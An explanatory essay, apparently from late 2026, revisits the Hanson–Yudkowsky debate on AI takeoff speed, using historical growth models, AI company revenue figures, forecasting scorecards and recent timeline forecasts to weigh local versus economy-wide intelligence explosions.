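Even if AI research speeds itself up, the rest of the economy may not follow. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the whole project goes only twice as fast. The growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti built a model around "weak links", the slow tasks that limit overall output. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), AI raises output in their model by just 4% by 2040, and a growth explosion perhaps becomes detectable some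 time after 2100.

The same article criticises the model for relying on the past 40 years or so and for treating all ideas alike. In the model, better ideas raise output, which pays for more research, but AI has no separate way to improve AI. The model also has no digital workers, and it spreads innovation across all tasks, though companies would have good reason to concentrate on the bottlenecks. These are substantial omissions for the question of recursive self-improvement. But the critic offers possible extensions, not a finished model, so nobody knows how much they would change the 4%.

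Weak links matter within AI research as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes gains that let the same computing power do more AI work from gains that reduce the share of research tasks only people can do. When tasks depend on one another, running more copies of the same AI helps less and less as long as people still have to do some of them. An intelligence explosion then depends on how quickly AI takes over those remaining tasks.

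Jones and Tonetti's result counts more against Hanson's expectations in the 2008 dispute than against Yudkowsky's, because Hanson expected world output itself to take off. Yudkowsky was worried about one AI's abilities, which could rise a long way before they showed up in world output.

### Three jumps in two million years

Hanson had worked out that expectation ten years earlier. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a model to estimates of world output since two million BC. He found three long periods, each with a roughly constant doubling time, and added the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison:

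| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140-fold |

The date for industry is late because the transition was gradual. When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, and in the model this doubling time was still falling towards 6.3 years. If another transition brought a similar speed-up, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

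In June 2008, six months before the hockey-stick post, Hanson repeated the forecast for a wider audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He wrote that after another such transition the economy would double in "a week to a month". He based this on a 15-year doubling time and a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, but those numbers give three weeks to three months. The 6.3-year doubling time from his earlier paper fits the published range better.

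Hanson thought the most likely cause of much faster growth was machines that could do most human mental work, probably computer copies of human brains. Factories could make these workers much faster than parents can raise children. Their cost would fall as quickly as the cost of computing, and a faster-growing economy would spend more on improving computers. So he expected growth far more explosive than anything in a dot-com business plan. But he considered it unlikely that, any time soon, a single machine would go through a series of innovations unnoticed within a week and then take over the world.

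By Hanson's own standard, this forecast deserves suspicion, because it rests on three speed-ups and only two of them involve an economy. It also depends heavily on the choice of model. Hanson's paper includes a version that adds four exponential curves and fits the data almost as well as the model he preferred, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. Its possible doubling times for the next mode go up to four years, about 160 times longer than the shortest estimate from his preferred model. He also checked what each model would have predicted from data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the following century, while the sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth and his preferred model predicted only 22-fold.

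The ancient data are thin. The paper has 54 data points for two million years, and its figures for the hunting era, before 10,000 BC, depend on estimates of about 10,000 people at the start and half a million around 750,000 BC. For most of the series, the output figures come from population estimates and the assumption that people lived near subsistence. The economist David Roodman, who has modelled the same history, wrote in a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that "the data are so bad" that elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than informal argument.

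Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reads the record as one continuous acceleration. He objects that Hanson's sum of exponentials implies that the growth processes behind farming and industry were already under way among our ape-like ancestors, too small to notice. His alternative adds random shocks to the equation from the exponent example. Using output since 10,000 BC, he estimates p at 1.55, slightly above the value that led to infinity at year 20 in that example. In the fitted model, the median year in which world output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could surge or collapse.

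An earlier use of this equation shows the danger of extending such a curve. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the equation to 2,000 years of population estimates and predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve described the past well, but the process behind it changed. Instead of growing ever faster, as they had predicted, the population was growing by only about 1% a year by 2020.

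Davidson (2021) explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that for most of the last 10,000 years, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop weakened once richer societies began having fewer children. Hanson gives this loop as his first example of an ordinary one, but on Davidson's account it produced a very long acceleration, so Hanson was too quick to treat such loops as unremarkable. The loop also suggests why AI might differ from most inventions. If machines can do the work of researchers, higher output can again pay for more researchers, without the delay of raising children.

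### One AI or the whole economy

Both men thought very fast growth was possible, so much of their disagreement was about where it would happen. Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff, in which one AI or project keeps its gains and leaves everyone else behind. Hanson expected a worldwide one, like the spread of farming and industry, which people could copy from one another.

Yudkowsky, in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, argued that AIs would find such copying much harder. Researchers in 2008 built their systems in incompatible ways and rarely reused what another system had learned. He thought an AI could rewrite its own code far more easily than it could sell the improvement to an AI with a different design. Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible forms and then settle on common standards. He also argued that a capable AI would need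 a vast amount of knowledge, which groups that share their work accumulate faster than those that work alone. The spillovers that make research effort hard to count today support Hanson's view, since they come from laboratories building on one another's ideas, but they don't show that a laboratory with a decisive lead would go on sharing.

Yudkowsky thought people would be in trouble even if the AIs did share. Human brains run slowly and nobody can upgrade them, so in an economy of fast minds people would be like a country that no one could invest in. Hanson's own figures offer little reassurance, since an economy that doubles every two weeks grows about 67-million-fold in a year. But people would have some warning if the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution did, relative to the pace of growth. Hanson calculated that the economy would then take three years from the first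 noticeable departure to reach annual doubling, and about two more to grow a million-fold. A local takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky feared might give no warning.

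## How the warning fares against AI progress since 2008

Hanson kept making the argument after the debate, though he came to rely less on business plans and more on how innovation accumulates. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, Hanson objected to one of its main premises, that a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources could go within weeks from weaker than one person to strong enough to take over the world. He argued that everyone else is already innovating as well as they can, so the project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, and that feedback loops would give it little advantage if they helped outsiders nearly as much.

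Hanson compared intelligence to industry, which took thousands of inventions in thousands of places to develop. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry and threatening the town with it. Hanson thought intelligence was similarly a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which needs its own well-made parts.

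In the same post he guessed that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, in September 2019, he still expected this to take at least a century. He thought the AI boom of the time resembled those of the 1960s and 1990s, when impressive demonstrations had also persuaded people that such software was near. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a bigger advance than most, but he thought it fitted the previous 70 years' pattern of many small advances and a few larger ones.

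The chance that human-level AI arrives surprisingly early depends on the size of the steps toward it. Suppose it is expected in 200 years on average. If it could arrive in one leap at any moment, the chance is about one in 200 each year, which Hanson said was high enough to justify preparing now. If it takes thousands of small steps, the arrival date varies much less, and the chance of it arriving in the next few years is far smaller. But this reasoning needs a separate estimate of how much work remains, and small steps can come in quick succession. Hanson relied on experienced AI researchers for that estimate, and said he would be very surprised to meet one who thought the field was close to human-level AI. Seven years later, Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, counts AI pioneers among those who take imminent superintelligence seriously.

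In 2023 Hanson proposed insurance against machines suddenly taking most jobs. A fund of shares, bonds and property would be split into two assets, one that pays only if this happens by a set date and one that pays only if it doesn't. Workers would buy the first. His example of such an event was labour force participation (the share of adults who have or want a job) falling from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years. If the risk were 1% a year, insuring a $30,000 wage would cost about $300 a year. The assets' prices would also show how likely investors thought the event was, while the imaginary founders in his warning had made up a probability of this kind.

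Hanson still strongly doubted that AI would take off suddenly. Hanania interviewed him for *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* after Yudkowsky told a podcast audience to expect death from AI very soon. In May 2023 Hanson asked readers to weigh a future with AI against one in which people forever prevent any AI that might take control. By 2026 he was mostly writing about other things. Of the twelve posts Hanson (2026) published between 18 September and 26 October, many concern what he calls cultural drift, and only "Don't Other AIs" has AI in its title.

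### Scoring the side predictions

During their debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky also made smaller predictions that events have since tested. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written soon after GPT-4's release in 2023, reviews these predictions by comparing how surprised a believer in each man's view would have been by what followed.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
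| Which comes first, AI or computer copies of brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, though both were very unsure |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help other projects? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| What matters most for progress? | Algorithms | Computing power and accumulated content | Hanson |
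| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Not much | A great deal | Unclear |
| Will a few big insights be enough? | Yes, about ten or fewer | No, many small ones | Leans to Hanson |

The post gives Hanson a slight lead overall. His lead is clearest on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a person's. But modern AI took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network much larger than its makers could have trained without graphics processors. The computing power used in the biggest training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020.

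Commenters dispute the verdict on sharing. Most AI systems now use similar neural networks, so an improvement found in one laboratory often works in another. But one commenter points out that language models can hardly exchange what they know except by training on each other's output, and another that companies mostly retrain their systems from scratch. Both are fair points in Yudkowsky's favour about AIs trading knowledge. But rivals' ability to copy a project's methods matters more to whether that project can leave everyone behind.

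The evidence conflicts on how much AI depends on human knowledge. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without studying human games, which Yudkowsky took as support for his view. But GPT-4 learned from a large part of everything people have written. The same commenter who mentions retraining says Yudkowsky clearly won on two broader questions, how soon powerful AI would come and how general its design would be, but sides with Hanson on large investments and on projects selling their output to the world.

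Yudkowsky has said that he came off better than Hanson. The seven questions are too few and too dependent on wording to settle that, and none is about takeoff itself. Hanson did well mostly on predictions about how widely progress spreads. His forecast of when AI would arrive, which the post doesn't score, has held up much worse.

### Revenue that did bend upwards

AI companies have now achieved the kind of sales growth that the founders in Hanson's warning only forecast. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the $1.4 billion it took in a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). An investor who had rejected such a plan because companies rarely grow that fast would have been wrong, and the rarity of such growth is no reason to doubt sales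 that have already happened.

Caution helps in forecasting whether the growth will continue. In May 2026 a commenter, JoshYou, noted that Anthropic had tripled its revenue in one quarter, a pace of about 80-fold a year. JoshYou expected that to slow, and asked how long the company would then keep growing at least tenfold a year. By Fortune's figures, revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, so the yearly pace fell from about 35-fold to less than fivefold that summer. Anthropic also went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

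Even growth of 47% a quarter cannot last long, because after five years at that rate Anthropic's revenue would exceed the world's present output. OpenAI's growth may already have slowed more than Anthropic's. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue, a recent month's sales scaled up to a year, at about $50 billion, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing", and two months is too short to establish a trend.

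In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) argues that revenue has reversed the burden of proof. People who distrust speculation and prefer measured trends used to have good reason to expect a long wait for powerful AI. Now, he thinks, the trends suggest that AI will be a large share of the economy within a decade, and anyone who expects a very long wait has to explain why growth would slow dramatically. Yarrow Bouchard replied under the post that nobody should extend a trend without explaining what causes it, giving the example of a car that is speeding up but will never pass the speed of light.

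Schubert's claim could hold even if growth slowed a lot. Anthropic's third-quarter sales are $68 billion at an annual rate, and OpenAI's $50 billion brings the total to about $118 billion, roughly 0.1% of world output. To reach 10% of today's world output in ten years, the two companies would need to grow about 58% a year, far below Anthropic's recent pace. But they would have to sustain that rate for a decade, and Bouchard is right that the revenue chart cannot show whether they will. It also cannot show whether AI will take over AI research, since AI products could earn a great deal without being nearly capable enough to do so.

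### Forecasts that were too low

Recent forecasts have mostly predicted too little AI progress, the opposite of the error Hanson warned about. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected more progress than most, but he too was well below the result on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. He predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models had reached 94% by September.

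One of Todd's examples may rest on a revenue figure that has since been corrected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd counted $100 billion by July. In October, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that a widely quoted $70 billion for OpenAI had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic's figures do. If Todd's July total was too high by the full $20 billion, the corrected total would be $80 billion, which is below the forecast. But the $118 billion calculated above uses OpenAI's lower figure, so the two companies passed $90 billion by the end of September at the latest. The correction may move the date by a couple of months, but the superforecasters' estimate was still too low.

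Todd's result covers only 18 months. Steep forecasts can do well in the short run and still fail later, as the founders' revenue forecasts showed, so Todd's scoring supports a five-year projection less than a one-year one.

Economic growth has not sped up comparably so far, and two economists who are very optimistic about AI doubt that it soon will. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening and will continue. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a reasonable expectation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could bring growth of 10–15% a year. An economy that grows 4.5% a year nearly doubles in 15 years, while one that grows 12% becomes more than five times as large.

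Hanson had told AI Impacts that he wanted someone to track the automation of American jobs as a rough measure of AI progress. Schubert gives the current labour force participation rate as 61%, well within the 58–67% range that a commenter reports for the years since the 1940s. The event in Hanson's insurance plan remains a long way off.

### The bend still ahead

Williams separates the direction of change in AI from its speed and scale. The evidence on direction is strong. Forecasts that automated research will produce superintelligence within a year or two depend on speed and require a change that nobody has yet observed.

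The most direct evidence for such a change comes from Anthropic. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its models, so it depends on how accurately those models rate their own contribution.

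Two figures, 1% in February and 26% in August, don't show where the trend will level off. An S-shaped curve through them would reach about two thirds in November and 92% the following February, but a curve that levels off at 30% would also fit.

The speed of research also depends on the tasks AI doesn't do. If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 35% faster. At 90%, it would go ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. Steady growth in AI's share of the work could therefore produce a hockey stick in the speed of research. Nearly all of that acceleration would come from automating the last few tasks, which may be the hardest to automate and for which there is no data yet.

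Another measure has risen more steadily. METR, an organisation that tests AI, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. Schubert gives a doubling time of three months, or a 16-fold rise in a year. Bouchard cites critics who think METR's methods are too flawed to support any forecast. Another commenter replies that groups using different tasks have found doubling times of about four months. Schubert acknowledges that the tasks are unusually well defined, so the trend may not carry over to messier work.

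The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development. They give AI a 35% to 65% chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before this update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

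Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (April 2025), he and Besiroglu rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion and expected human-level AI after 2045, though they also expected the economy eventually to double every year or two. Like Hanson, they expected explosive growth but doubted that AI itself would leap ahead suddenly. By November 2026, Erdil had moved somewhat towards the faster forecasts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

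In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI's abilities to improve quickly, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI could write and test nearly all of a laboratory's code while people still spent months deciding which experiments to run. Narayanan had already argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He allows that recursive self-improvement could cause a break that his framework does not cover.

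Cotra (2026) says in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that many people who expect human-level AI soon now expect the world to change slowly afterwards. To make the disagreement about speed measurable, Cotra suggests asking how many years of progress at the old pace fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in one year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. A forecast of two years implies a much slower takeoff than a forecast of a hundred, and people could check these forecasts.

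More discussion alone may not bring the two sides together. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that they stayed far apart even when they had an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that their disagreement comes from their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. This resembles the 2008 disagreement over which past cases to compare AI with.

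### One project or many

So far, AI progress looks more like Hanson's shared growth than a single project pulling far ahead of everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell their models widely, and Anthropic reached OpenAI's scale within about a year, which suggests a lead in this industry is hard to keep. Progress has also drawn on enormous amounts of hardware. Epoch AI data cited in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* show the world's AI computing capacity doubling every seven months.

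But growth has been more concentrated than Hanson's blacksmith comparison suggests. A few companies do much of the most advanced work. One of them could do a large share of the world's AI research while making up a tiny share of the world economy. To pull ahead, it would need to outpace only its few close rivals, which is much easier than out-innovating the whole world.

The record is also a weaker test of Yudkowsky's view than it seems. In a 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, who expects gradual change, Yudkowsky said he expected roughly business as usual until a sharp break. Shared progress up to 2026 is consistent with that view. Christiano objected that others have little reason to trust a view that predicts nothing unusual before the break, and he asked for bets.

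Yudkowsky and Christiano found one clear difference between their forecasts. Yudkowsky put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 16% or more, and Christiano put it below 4%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by at least four to one and shows that AI can improve at a task much faster than a careful gradualist expects. It doesn't show that one project can keep such a gain to itself, since two companies reached the standard in the same month.

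### Questions for a forecast of superhuman AI before 2028

The AI Futures Project's estimate of 35–65% is a good case on which to try Hanson's warning, because it is specific and its deadline is close. Someone who takes the warning seriously could ask:

- **How much of the rise has already happened?** AI's share of research work has risen sharply at Anthropic. AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is still a projection.
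- **Would the same evidence appear if the forecast were wrong?** Research at one laboratory would speed up if AI were about to automate all of it, but also if AI were about to stall on open-ended work. Continued acceleration after AI has taken over the coding, at several laboratories, would be much stronger evidence.
- **How much depends on a single number?** The authors moved their dates forward sharply, mainly because of one estimate of how much AI speeds up research. If that estimate is too high, their dates are probably too early.
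- **How have similar forecasts done?** Over the past 18 months, high forecasts of AI progress have beaten low ones. There is no such record for forecasts of AI that replaces its own researchers, because it has not happened yet.
- **Will the forecasters still be around when the forecast falls due?** Managers who promise growth in year five have often moved on by then. The AI Futures Project will have its answer by January 2028.
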